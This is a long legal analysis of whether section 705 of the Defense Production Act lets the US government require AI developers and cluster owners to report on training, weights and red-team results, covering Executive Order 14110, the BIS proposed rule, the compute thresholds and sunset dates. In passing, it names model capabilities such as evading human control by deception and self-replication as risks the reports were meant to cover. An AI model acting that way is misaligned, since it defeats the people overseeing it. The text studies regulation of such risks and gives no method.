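# Can the Defense Production Act's Section 705 Lawfully Require Reports on AI Training?

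## The Defense Production Act and the AI reports demanded in 2023

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States statute that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. Most of it concerns the production and delivery of goods, but section 705 concerns information. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the DPA to require developers of very large AI models to report to the Commerce Department. The order also required reports from owners of very large computing clusters, which are sets of networked chips in one data center that can train such models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lawyers still dispute whether the Act allowed these requirements, and any later President who wants the same reports without a new law from Congress will probably face the same dispute.

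### The Act and its three surviving titles

Congress enacted the DPA on September 8, 1950, less than three months after war broke out in Korea. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service history, traces the statute to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the executive branch broad authority over industry during the Second World War. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945, and the Truman administration wanted it back. The 1942 act had also let the President collect information, records and reports in order to enforce it, so the practice of pairing power over companies with power to seek information from them predates the DPA.

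The 1950 Act had seven titles. Four of them let the government requisition property, fix wages and prices, force settlements of some labor disputes, and control consumer and real-estate credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953, and only Titles I, III and VII remain.

Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The President can also allocate scarce materials. Title III lets the government support new productive capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to purchase, and government equipment installed in private factories. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the Act's definitions, antitrust protection for certain voluntary agreements among companies, a reserve of executives whom the government can call up in an emergency, and the government's power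 to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) is also in Title VII. It lets the President require any person to supply information, file reports, keep records, open books and premises to inspection, and testify under oath, to the extent necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Since 2003 it has expressly covered industry studies, which assess whether the industrial base (the companies, facilities and skills available to supply national defense) can meet defense needs.

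Nearly all of the Act's powers depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has broadened over the decades well beyond military matters. Most of the powers also have a sunset, a date on which they end unless Congress extends them. By Neenan and Nicastro's count, Congress had extended them 53 times by 2023, often with short stopgaps, and had sometimes let the Act expire and then revived it retroactively.

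### What Executive Order 14110 required

The reporting duty is in section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The stated aim, which Biden tied to the DPA, was to keep "safe, reliable, and effective AI" available for purposes including national defense and protecting critical infrastructure. Section 4.2(a) cites the Act without specifying section 705, which the Commerce Department cited later.

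The first group that had to report was companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The order's examples were models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit software flaws against many targets, or evade human control by deception.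 A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

These companies had to report on an ongoing basis, and the subjects were quite different from one another:

- **Training.** Current or planned activities in training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process.
- **Weights.** Who owns and who possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them. The weights are the learned parameters; whoever has a copy of them can run the model.
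- **Red-team results.** How the model did in red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to find its dangerous abilities or flaws, together with what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Biden had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, up to 270 days to write guidance for red-team tests, but the reports were due to start in 90. Until the guidance came out, companies had to disclose the results of any tests they had already run on certain subjects, but the interim wording did not require them to run any. The subjects were biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, a model's use of software or tools to affect real or virtual events, and the chance that a model could copy or spread itself.

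The second group was any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. These are much simpler questions, similar to asking a steel company how many furnaces it runs.

Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose separate regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rent computing power to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The White House based these regulations on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an already declared national emergency over cyberattacks, so doubts about the DPA do not affect them.

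### The thresholds, with a worked example

A company can't easily tell in advance whether a model will turn out to be dangerous, so the reporting duty needed a measurable trigger. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions and update them regularly. Interim thresholds applied until the Secretary did so. The duty covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication or addition). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The duty covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

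The model and cluster numbers fit together. Take a cluster exactly at the line and suppose, unrealistically, that it runs at its full theoretical speed the whole time:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

A million seconds is about 11.6 days, so a reportable cluster is roughly one that could, in theory, train a reportable model in under two weeks. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of peak, the same run takes about 29 days.

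How much hardware is that? The H100, made by the American chip company Nvidia, was the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order. Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of it list two speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training. The "dense" figure is about 989 trillion operations per second. The "sparse" figure is twice that, about 1,979 trillion, and it assumes that half the numbers in a model's weights are zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Dividing 10^20 by each gives:

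- dense: about 101,000 chips
- sparse: about 50,500 chips

That's a big gap for a legal threshold. Biden's interim condition referred only to a theoretical maximum and didn't specify which figure to use, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the duty did not apply while an official argued that it did. The dense figure is the more sensible reading because developers do not usually train large models with this kind of sparsity, and the Commerce Department later adopted that figure. But neither the order nor the later proposal specified the arithmetic precision to use. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a count based on 8-bit arithmetic would bring the dense requirement back down to about 50,500 chips.

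A company could also meet one trigger without the other. A developer with 20,000 H100s is far below the cluster threshold, but at full dense speed those chips would pass 10^26 operations in about 59 days, making the model reportable. The biological threshold of 10^23 operations is easier still to reach. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do so in about 28 hours, which puts it within reach of a well-funded university laboratory or a mid-sized biotechnology company, whereas the general threshold was aimed at a handful of technology giants.

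### The first reports, the proposed rule and the revocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that surveys the industrial base, sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The survey went to the companies that BIS believed were building or planning to build potential dual-use foundation models. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, publicly reported this three days later. BIS did collect information this way, so the government used its claimed power at least once before anyone had settled whether the law granted it.

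A survey is a single request, so BIS turned to a regulation to get reports "on an ongoing basis", as Biden had directed. It released a proposed rule on September 9, 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, published the text two days later at volume 89, page 73612. BIS proposed to add the AI reports to its existing regulations on industrial-base surveys, and this time it cited section 705, both the general power and the sentence on industry studies.

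The proposal would have required companies to file quarterly notices, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing every activity planned for the next six months that crossed a threshold. The notices could be short because BIS would then send questions to get the details. A company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

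BIS also changed some of the technical conditions:

| | Interim conditions, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | over 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
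| Cluster network | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | a single data center | no such condition |

The higher network speed threshold would have excluded clusters with slower links. Dropping the single-data-center condition could have brought others in, because machines in separate buildings could in principle count together if the links between them were fast enough. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Chip makers' advertised speeds follow the same convention, and so do the chip counts above.

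Other changes went beyond the arithmetic. The proposed duty covered any AI training run above 10^26 operations, with no separate requirement that the model meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS's explanatory text refers to dual-use models at the same point, so the omission may have been loose drafting. Besides training, weights and red-team results, BIS added a fourth category of information, covering anything else on the safety and reliability of dual-use models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. In the Federal Register, BIS attributes this category to section 4.2(a)(i) of Biden's order, but that section lists only the other three. The fourth is open-ended enough to cover almost anything the agency might want to ask, and BIS added that its questions need not stay within the four categories.

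The proposal would have reached very few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The lower bound of zero makes sense because the thresholds were so new, and in 2024 the duty mostly concerned companies' plans.

BIS had to explain why an Act about defense production covered reports on AI, and its explanation is the closest thing to an official legal theory of them. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would soon want to build dual-use foundation models into their products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could make such models, in case it had to stimulate development. It needed safety and reliability data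 because an unpredictable model is of little use where accidents kill people, and security data because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. The last part of the argument moved from the military's own use of AI to dangerous capabilities, which BIS wanted to know about so that the defense industrial base could prepare for enemies who use AI models to develop weapons, and so that the government could judge whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

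Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) told defense contractors that the government might use the answers to identify models secure enough for defense applications and to find gaps it would pay to close. Learning what industry can do, then buying or subsidizing what is missing, is a recognizable use of the DPA. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), however, said in its public announcement that the information was vital for ensuring that AI technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability and carry limited risk of misuse. A reader who saw only the announcement might understandably think that BIS was proposing a safety regulation.

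BIS never got to test either version. In the AGORA database, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from mid-November 2024. On January 20, 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS does not appear to have since issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, but the proposal has lost its main instruction and is effectively dead. The rescission ended Biden's direction to Commerce after just under fifteen months but did not change the DPA, which only Congress can amend.

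### What the government relies on now

The current approach is voluntary. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order never mentions the DPA and disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

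It is less clear whether the framework itself draws on the DPA. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalized it, but gave no details. The text was still not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system, which suggests that it may be less voluntary than described. Still, a scheme that companies join by choice doesn't need a power to compel them, and nothing public points to section 705. The same is true of the safety commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation. A major developer can decline to take part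 in either arrangement, an obvious weakness that the Congressional Research Service raises about the framework.

The DPA came up again in AI policy in February 2026, in a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic that Grantham-Philips (2026) covers in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The dispute concerned the government's use of the company's AI, not reports on training, but it shows that an administration with no interest in Biden's order may still turn to the same statute.

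### The legal question

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 authorizes the government to require reports like those demanded in 2023. BIS collected survey answers from companies, but the executive order was revoked before the proposed rule could take effect, so companies had no final regulation to challenge. The question therefore has to be answered from the statute, the history of its use and general principles of administrative law.

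The government's best argument is that the AI reports are an ordinary industrial-base survey. On this view, the military and its suppliers will need advanced AI, section 705 lets the President ask what industry can supply, and training plans, security measures and test results are the modern version of production figures. The opposing view is that BIS was using a defense-supply statute to supervise the safety of a commercial technology, in peacetime and on a permanent quarterly schedule, when Congress had passed no law on the subject. The two sides can agree on nearly every fact above but disagree about whether the power to find out what industry can do for national defense also lets the government require reports on the risks a private company's AI model might pose to the public.

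## Is the power in force, and who may use it?

A company that receives a demand under section 705 should first check whether the section is in force that day. It is one of the DPA powers with an expiration date, and Congress has moved that date three times since November 2025. On December 8, 2026, section 705 was in force with three days left.

### A date that keeps moving

Section 717(a) ends Titles I, III and VII on a fixed date but exempts four provisions, and section 705 isn't one of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the four: the bar on wage and price controls without Congress's approval, the liability shield for companies that obey DPA orders, the provision for voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign takeovers.

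A 2018 law set most of the Act to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress did not extend it in time, and those provisions lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown, until *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025) revived them on November 12. Lapses this long are rare, but the Congressional Research Service notes another from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting of the Gulf War.

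The November law lasted only until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress moved the date to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy. The next extension came in a stopgap, a law that keeps agencies running when Congress hasn't passed their regular funding. Smith (2026), in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, reports that the Senate passed the stopgap 90-6 and the House 370-48, and that it became law on September 2. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends the DPA in a single sentence that replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717(a). The enacted law moved several other expiring powers in that draft to December 11.

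December 11 is a Friday. On the Tuesday before it, two bills could have carried another extension, and Congress had passed neither:

- A new stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would fund the government until March 19, 2027. That new funding date would not extend the DPA by itself. It amends Division A of the September law, whereas the Senate's draft of that law put the DPA extension in Division B, so Congress would have to change section 717(a) separately.
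- The other was the final text of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The previous year's act had extended the DPA, so this would be a natural place to do it again.

Neither bill has a division named for the DPA, but either could still contain an extension. The August draft put its extension between a food-aid program and fees for chemical regulation, and both December bills have a division for miscellaneous matters. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, describes Senate leaders trying to combine the spending and defense bills while House leaders reportedly preferred to pass funding alone. For any demand made after December 11, a lawyer therefore has to check section 717(a) again, along with any new amendment to section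 705.

### Reports that fall due during a lapse

Section 705 seems written to address this problem. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, it gives the President the power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", where "chapter" means the DPA. Yet section 717(a) ends section 705 itself on the sunset date, so it is unclear how section 705 could give the President two more years.

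On the stricter reading, the government's power to demand reports stops at the sunset and returns only when Congress revives the Act. Congress listed the provisions that outlive the sunset and left section 705 off the list, which a court would normally treat as complete. The editors of the U.S. Code also print a note under section 705 that refers readers to the sunset clause for the section's termination, although such notes are not law and this one does not address the two-year phrase.

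The other reading is that section 717(a) ends the Act's main powers, while the two-year phrase gives investigators time to finish their work. Courts try to give every phrase some effect, and the stricter reading gives this one almost none. Section 706 also weighs against the stricter reading. Its saving clause allows lawsuits and prosecutions over liabilities or offenses that arose before a DPA power ended, even if the case begins after the termination date. Section 706 is also in Title VII and also missing from the list of exceptions, so if termination ended everything in such a section, the saving clause would lapse just when it was needed. Congress evidently expected some of Title VII to remain in effect after the sunset.

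That argument is good but not conclusive. A federal statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, preserves liabilities incurred under temporary laws after those laws expire, so the government could prosecute old violations even if section 706 expired. No similar general rule preserves a power to ask for new information.

A government lawyer might go further and argue that the two years have never begun. Four provisions of the DPA are permanent, so in one sense the Act is always "in effect". That reading is too broad, because section 705 would then never expire and its absence from the list of exceptions would have no effect.

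BIS's proposed schedule shows what is at stake. Suppose that BIS had made its 2024 rule final and that the rule had survived the change of administration. Companies would have owed a quarterly notice on October 15, 2025, two weeks into the lapse. The two readings would have treated that notice, and others around it, as follows:

| | Power ends at the sunset | Two-year tail survives |
|---|---|---|
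| Notice due in July 2025, never filed | Violation remains punishable | Violation remains punishable |
| Notice due on October 15, 2025 | No duty to file during the lapse | Duty continues if the notice still helps enforce or administer the Act |
| New questions sent on October 20, 2025 | No power to ask them | Allowed on the same condition, which is harder to meet |

On the stricter reading, Congress could still revive the Act retroactively, as it has before. But the Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make conduct criminal after it occurs, so prosecutors could not punish a company for failing to file a notice that no law required at the time.

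The tail reading fits the text better, but it would give the government only limited help, because even during the two years a demand must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. After the sunset, the government would still have old violations to investigate and a few permanent provisions to administer, such as voluntary agreements and foreign-takeover reviews. A new quarterly program on AI training has little connection to either. The government's best reply is the 2003 sentence on industry studies, which describes what "the authority of the President under this section" includes and so arguably lasts as long as the rest of that authority. No court appears to have settled the point, and an agency that wants AI reports would be wise to send its questions while the Act is plainly in force.

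### From the President to the Commerce Department

Congress gave section 705 to the President, who does not personally send surveys to technology companies. The standing link to the agencies is Executive Order 13603, *National Defense Resources Preparedness*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012. The chain has three steps:

1. The order gives the head of each agency the President's Title VII powers, with some exceptions, for use in carrying out the DPA functions that the order assigns to that agency.
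2. It assigns the Secretary of Commerce the Title I powers over all materials, services and facilities that no other department handles. Food goes to Agriculture and energy to the Energy Department, for example, while chips and computing services fall into Commerce's remainder.
3. It lets agency heads pass their powers down, and BIS uses them to run industrial-base surveys.

Presidents change these assignments without amending the statute. In March 2020 Trump gave Title VII powers to the health and homeland security secretaries for the response to COVID-19. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he let the two departments each use certain energy powers independently, and traces those assignments to the 2012 order.

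A new executive order on AI is therefore not strictly necessary. Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to use a power it already held, and revoking that order removed the instruction but left the 2012 delegation in place. BIS's ordinary survey work continues. According to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey in November 2026 of about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

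A President still has good reasons to sign an order. Commerce acting alone would have to connect each AI question to its own DPA functions, because the 2012 order delegates the subpoena power only for particular functions, mainly priorities, allocations and the expansion of productive capacity. Section 705 also leaves what is necessary to the President's discretion, so a court might give more weight to a judgment the President made personally. But an order can't expand the statute, and Commerce is unlikely to require reports while the White House prefers a voluntary framework.

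### A similar power with no sunset

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, contains a provision worded nearly the same as section 705. That provision, 10 U.S.C. 4818, allows the President to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It has no sunset, so a lapse in the DPA would not affect it.

It serves a different purpose, because the information must be necessary or appropriate to administering the surrounding provisions on the defense industrial base. Under those provisions, the Secretary of Defense assesses whether American industry can meet military needs. They define the industrial base to include research, development and information technology, so an AI developer fits the definition fairly easily.

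Section 4818 defines national defense more narrowly than the DPA does. Its definition covers military and atomic energy production, military assistance to other countries, stockpiling, space, and directly related activity, but not homeland security or the protection of critical infrastructure. The definition bears more directly on the section's confidentiality rule than on its grant of power, but a court would probably still treat it as a sign of what Congress intended.

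Section 4818 could plausibly support some of the 2023 reports. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in how much computing capacity exists, which companies can train models it might buy, and whether a foreign military could steal the weights. Test results on whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon are harder to justify, because the main danger is to civilians. The government could argue that troops face the same weapons, but it could no longer rely on homeland security, which is the easier argument.

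Executive Order 13603 delegates powers under the DPA. Section 4818 is not part of the DPA, so Commerce would need a separate delegation to use it. For a narrow set of military questions during a lapse, section 4818 is still a safer basis than the two-year tail.

### The bill to renew the Act until 2031

A longer renewal is pending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, dated February 25, 2026, would move the sunset to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41-0 on April 15. It had no Senate companion bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

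Most of the bill concerns the DPA's other powers. It would confine Title I to declared emergencies, add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, and raise the fines for defying section 705. It would also stop the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, but this would have little effect on questions about chips and test results. The Congressional Research Service describes no change to the section's basic grant of power. The question about the two-year tail would therefore probably remain, though it would not matter again until 2031.

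One provision of the bill would create an emerging technology subcommittee within the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body, to analyze how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense. The provision suggests that the bill's drafters see AI as a proper DPA subject, but it would not require developers to report anything. An unpassed bill is also weak evidence of what the existing Act means.

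Despite the unanimous committee vote, Congress extended the DPA for only about ten weeks in September. A draft amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in June appears designed to attach DPA changes to the defense authorization bill. H.R. 7688 will die when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or add it to a larger bill first.

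## What the words of section 705 authorize

Even when section 705 is in force, the government has to show that the section's words cover the reports it wants. It can argue that AI reports help it run another part of the DPA, such as the priority orders in Title I or the loans and purchases in Title III. It can also argue that the reports are an industry study, which Congress named in 2003 as a permitted use. BIS drew on both arguments in 2024 without clearly separating them, although they have different weaknesses.

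### What officials may demand, and from whom

Section 705(a) starts by giving the President a general power to use "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The survey that BIS sent in January 2024 and the regulation it proposed that September are therefore both acceptable forms. "Or otherwise" is broad enough to cover a letter or an online questionnaire.

The power extends to "any person", which section 702 of the DPA defines to include individuals, corporations, partnerships and any other organized group. Section 702 also defines a narrower term, "defense contractor", but Congress did not use it in section 705. An AI company or a university can't avoid the questions just because it has never sold anything to the military.

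Quarterly AI reports are plainly among the "reports" that section 705 lets officials require. The section also lets them require companies to keep records, a duty that makes sense only over time, so Congress must have expected some obligations to continue. But section 705 only lets officials gather information, through means such as reports, inspections and sworn testimony. It does not let them order a company to run a new test, change a model or delay a release. BIS could ask for the results of red-team tests that a company had already run, but it would need other authority to order more.

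The main limit in section 705 is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act and the regulations or orders issued under it. The words "or appropriate" make this limit fairly loose, since useful information can qualify even if officials could manage without it. The "administration" requirement is harder for the government to meet, because the information has to help run the DPA, not just be valuable to officials.

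It would be circular to argue that the reference to "orders" covers the reports because they were necessary to administer Executive Order 14110, which relied on the DPA. If that argument worked, a President could create any reporting duty by executive order and then cite the order as the reason for the duty. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (November 2023) states that an executive order has the force of law only if the President's power comes from the Constitution or from Congress, but it leaves open whether the DPA supplied that power.

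### Why Congress added industry studies in 2003

The second sentence of section 705(a) states that the President's authority "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of the industrial base.

Commerce was already doing such studies when it asked for this sentence. Executive Order 12656, signed by President Ronald Reagan in 1988, assigned emergency-preparedness work to the agencies and told Commerce to analyze whether commercial industry could support national defense. Commerce used section 705 to collect the data, but the section did not mention studies. Karan Bhatia, then a senior Commerce official, raised this with a House subcommittee in March 2003 in *Statement of Karan K. Bhatia* and supported a change to clarify the link between section 705 and the 1988 order. In a second statement with the same title, given to the Senate Banking Committee in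 June, Bhatia said he was confident that the existing practice matched Congress's intent and asked for "a slight amendment" to make that explicit.

The House Committee on Financial Services' *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003) also describes the change as small, listing it among three "minor technical amendments" and explaining that section 705 did not specifically refer to the studies under the 1988 order. The enacted law, U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 195*, places the sentence under the heading "Clarification of Presidential Authority".

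Nobody mentioned the new sentence in the House debate of October 15, 2003 (Congressional Record, 2003). The two members managing the bill agreed that all of the Act's powers could be used to protect critical infrastructure, which bears on the meaning of national defense. Representative Ron Paul, who wrote the only dissent in the committee's report, objected to the whole Act rather than to the new sentence. He worried that a future President might use the DPA to impose a national school curriculum, on the theory that defense needs an educated population.

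This history helps the government in one respect, because it shows that senators had notice that Commerce questioned ordinary civilian businesses about defense needs. Bhatia told the Senate that Commerce was studying parachutes, munitions batteries, shipbuilders' subcontractors, and textiles and apparel, and most clothing companies are ordinary civilian businesses. But everyone who explained the amendment said it clarified existing practice, and the examples concerned matters like capacity and dependence on foreign materials. It would therefore be hard to persuade a court that Congress had created a power to monitor dangerous technologies without saying so.

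### The provisions that Biden and BIS cited

Executive Order 14110 cited the DPA as a whole without naming a section. Biden's aim of keeping reliable AI available concerns supply, which fits the DPA, but the order did not explain which of the Act's powers the reports would help administer.

BIS was more specific in the Federal Register. Its explanation cited three provisions in support of the reports:

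- **50 U.S.C. 4502(a)(7)**, a finding by Congress that defense production depends on the competitiveness of American industry generally.
- **50 U.S.C. 4552(14)**, the definition of national defense. BIS quoted only the first sentence, leaving out the one on emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure.
- **50 U.S.C. 4555(a)**, which is section 705(a), including both the general power and the sentence on industry studies.

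BIS concluded that AI's importance to defense industries required "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". It expected the answers to inform actions such as stimulating the development of models. The government takes such actions under Title III, but BIS never cited Title III or Title I.

The omission could have mattered in court, because judges generally uphold an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. BIS had a chance to fix this before issuing a final rule, and a future administration could avoid the problem from the start by naming the power and the decisions the information would serve.

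### Reports that help the government use Title I or Title III

One well-recognized role of section 705 is to support the DPA's other powers. Neenan and Nicastro note that the President may need extensive information from private companies to use those powers properly, especially the ones in Title III.

The dispute is over when BIS may ask questions. A company could argue that officials "administer" Title III only when they are using it, so BIS would first have to be considering a particular loan, purchase or priority order. BIS did not identify one in 2024.

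That reading is too strict, because the Act requires officials to know a good deal before they act. Before the government buys or subsidizes anything under section 303, the President must normally determine that:

1. a shortfall in the industrial base threatens national defense;
2. American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide what is missing in time; and
3. the proposed action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

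The President can't delegate the shortfall finding, but someone still has to gather the evidence for it. Section 301 allows loan guarantees for "current or projected shortfalls", so officials also have to forecast. Under Title I, the President can force a contract only on a company he finds capable of performing it. If officials could collect information only after deciding to act, they would mostly have to guess when making these findings.

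But the mere possibility of using a power can't be enough either, because Title I covers materials, services and facilities of nearly every kind, and almost any fact about any business might someday matter to a priority order. The textile study suggests a more sensible limit. The military buys uniforms, so officials have a good reason to ask a mill how much cloth it could produce in a month. They would find it much harder to justify asking about the mill's advertising plans. A workable test would be whether officials can name a DPA decision that the answer might change, although no court appears to have adopted such a test for section 705.

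Some AI questions pass this test easily. Suppose the military suddenly needed 50,000 advanced chips for three months. Title I lets the President allocate facilities, which the Act defines to include buildings and the services relating to their use. A list of large clusters with their locations and computing power would show which data centers could meet the need, and officials would want that list before the crisis. Preparation is part of administering Title I, because Congress required the agencies that run the priorities system to have rules for both emergency and nonemergency conditions.

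A test of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons is harder to connect to Title I or Title III. BIS argued that the results could show whether the government needed to invest in countering dangerous capabilities. For example, the government might use Title III to expand production of detection equipment after learning that the threat had grown. That would be a DPA decision, but BIS would have to explain why it needed each developer's test results to make it.

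Section 107 might have given BIS a stronger basis for some of its security questions. It directs the President to make sure that critical technology items are available from "reliable sources" in peacetime and in emergencies. A developer is arguably not a reliable source if a foreign government could sabotage its models. But "critical technology" means technology that the President has designated as essential to national defense, and BIS cited neither section 107 nor any such designation for AI.

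### Are quarterly reports an industry study?

The industry-study argument avoids the timing problem, since the 2003 sentence requires no planned loan or order. Its main difficulty is whether the AI reports count as a "study". Commerce expected to finish the studies that Bhatia described, each assessing the health of a particular sector. BIS proposed AI reports with no end date and did not promise a finished assessment. Section 705(a) also requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power, a requirement that fits a bounded project better than permanent monitoring.

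The government can reply that Congress wanted assessment to be continuous. Under section 2(b)(1), the agencies responsible for defense acquisition "should continuously assess" whether industry can meet production requirements in peacetime and in emergencies. A single survey of AI would also go out of date quickly. In 2024, BIS thought that virtually no existing model had crossed its training threshold, so a survey that ended that year would have collected almost no information about the industry.

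This is a good reply for questions about capacity. But section 2(b)(1) is only a statement of policy, and it concerns the supply of producers, materials and skilled workers. It gives much less support to repeated questions about whether a model might deceive its operators.

Another argument a company might make, that the government may ask questions for a study but may not impose a reporting schedule, is weak. It relies on the fact that the general power lists information, reports, records and inspections, while the 2003 sentence mentions only information. But a report is an ordinary way to obtain information, and the 2003 sentence describes part of an existing power, so the tools of that power presumably remain available.

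The words "in order to perform" are a more serious obstacle, because the information has to be for a study. BIS wrote that it wanted current information for policy decisions about industry's competitiveness and ability to support national defense. If BIS had also committed to, say, an annual assessment of American AI capacity for the Pentagon, it could have defended the quarterly reports much more easily as data for that assessment.

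### Does "includes" add a new power?

The word "includes" leaves room for disagreement about what the 2003 sentence added. The sentence may only give an example of information that helps administer the DPA, or it may add a separate power to study industry, whether or not the study serves any other part of the Act.

The first reading is better. In *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber Co.* (1941), the Supreme Court explained that "including" normally introduces an illustration of a general principle. The heading of the 2003 provision and the explanations from Commerce and the House committee also support this reading. Under it, the provision still serves a purpose, because Commerce had asked Congress to remove a doubt about its studies. That answers the usual objection that courts avoid readings that make a sentence redundant.

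If the sentence on industry studies only gives an example of administering the Act, the government loses just the argument that calling something a study frees it from the Act's purposes. The sentence would still mean that Congress has accepted genuine industry studies as part of administering the Act, so BIS would not have to connect each study to a pending purchase. Reports that fall outside any normal idea of a study could also still qualify by serving Title I or Title III, because an example does not limit the category to itself.

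### Do AI companies belong to the industrial base?

Section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base", which Congress did not define. It did define "domestic industrial base" and several related terms, which are shortened here:

| Term in section 702 | Meaning | Application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic industrial base | Domestic sources that supply materials or services for national defense, or that one would reasonably expect to | Developers that sell to the military, and probably others that could |
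| Domestic source | A business that does nearly all the work required under a federal contract for critical items in the US or Canada, and buys nearly all the parts from similar businesses | Doubtful for a developer with no such contract |
| Industrial resources | Materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment that an efficient, modern defense industrial base needs | Models and computing that defense suppliers need |
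| Services | Efforts needed for, or incidental to, producing or using industrial resources, or other defense programs | Rented computing, or online access to a model, for those purposes |
| Facilities | Buildings and other improvements to land, with services relating to their use | Data centers |

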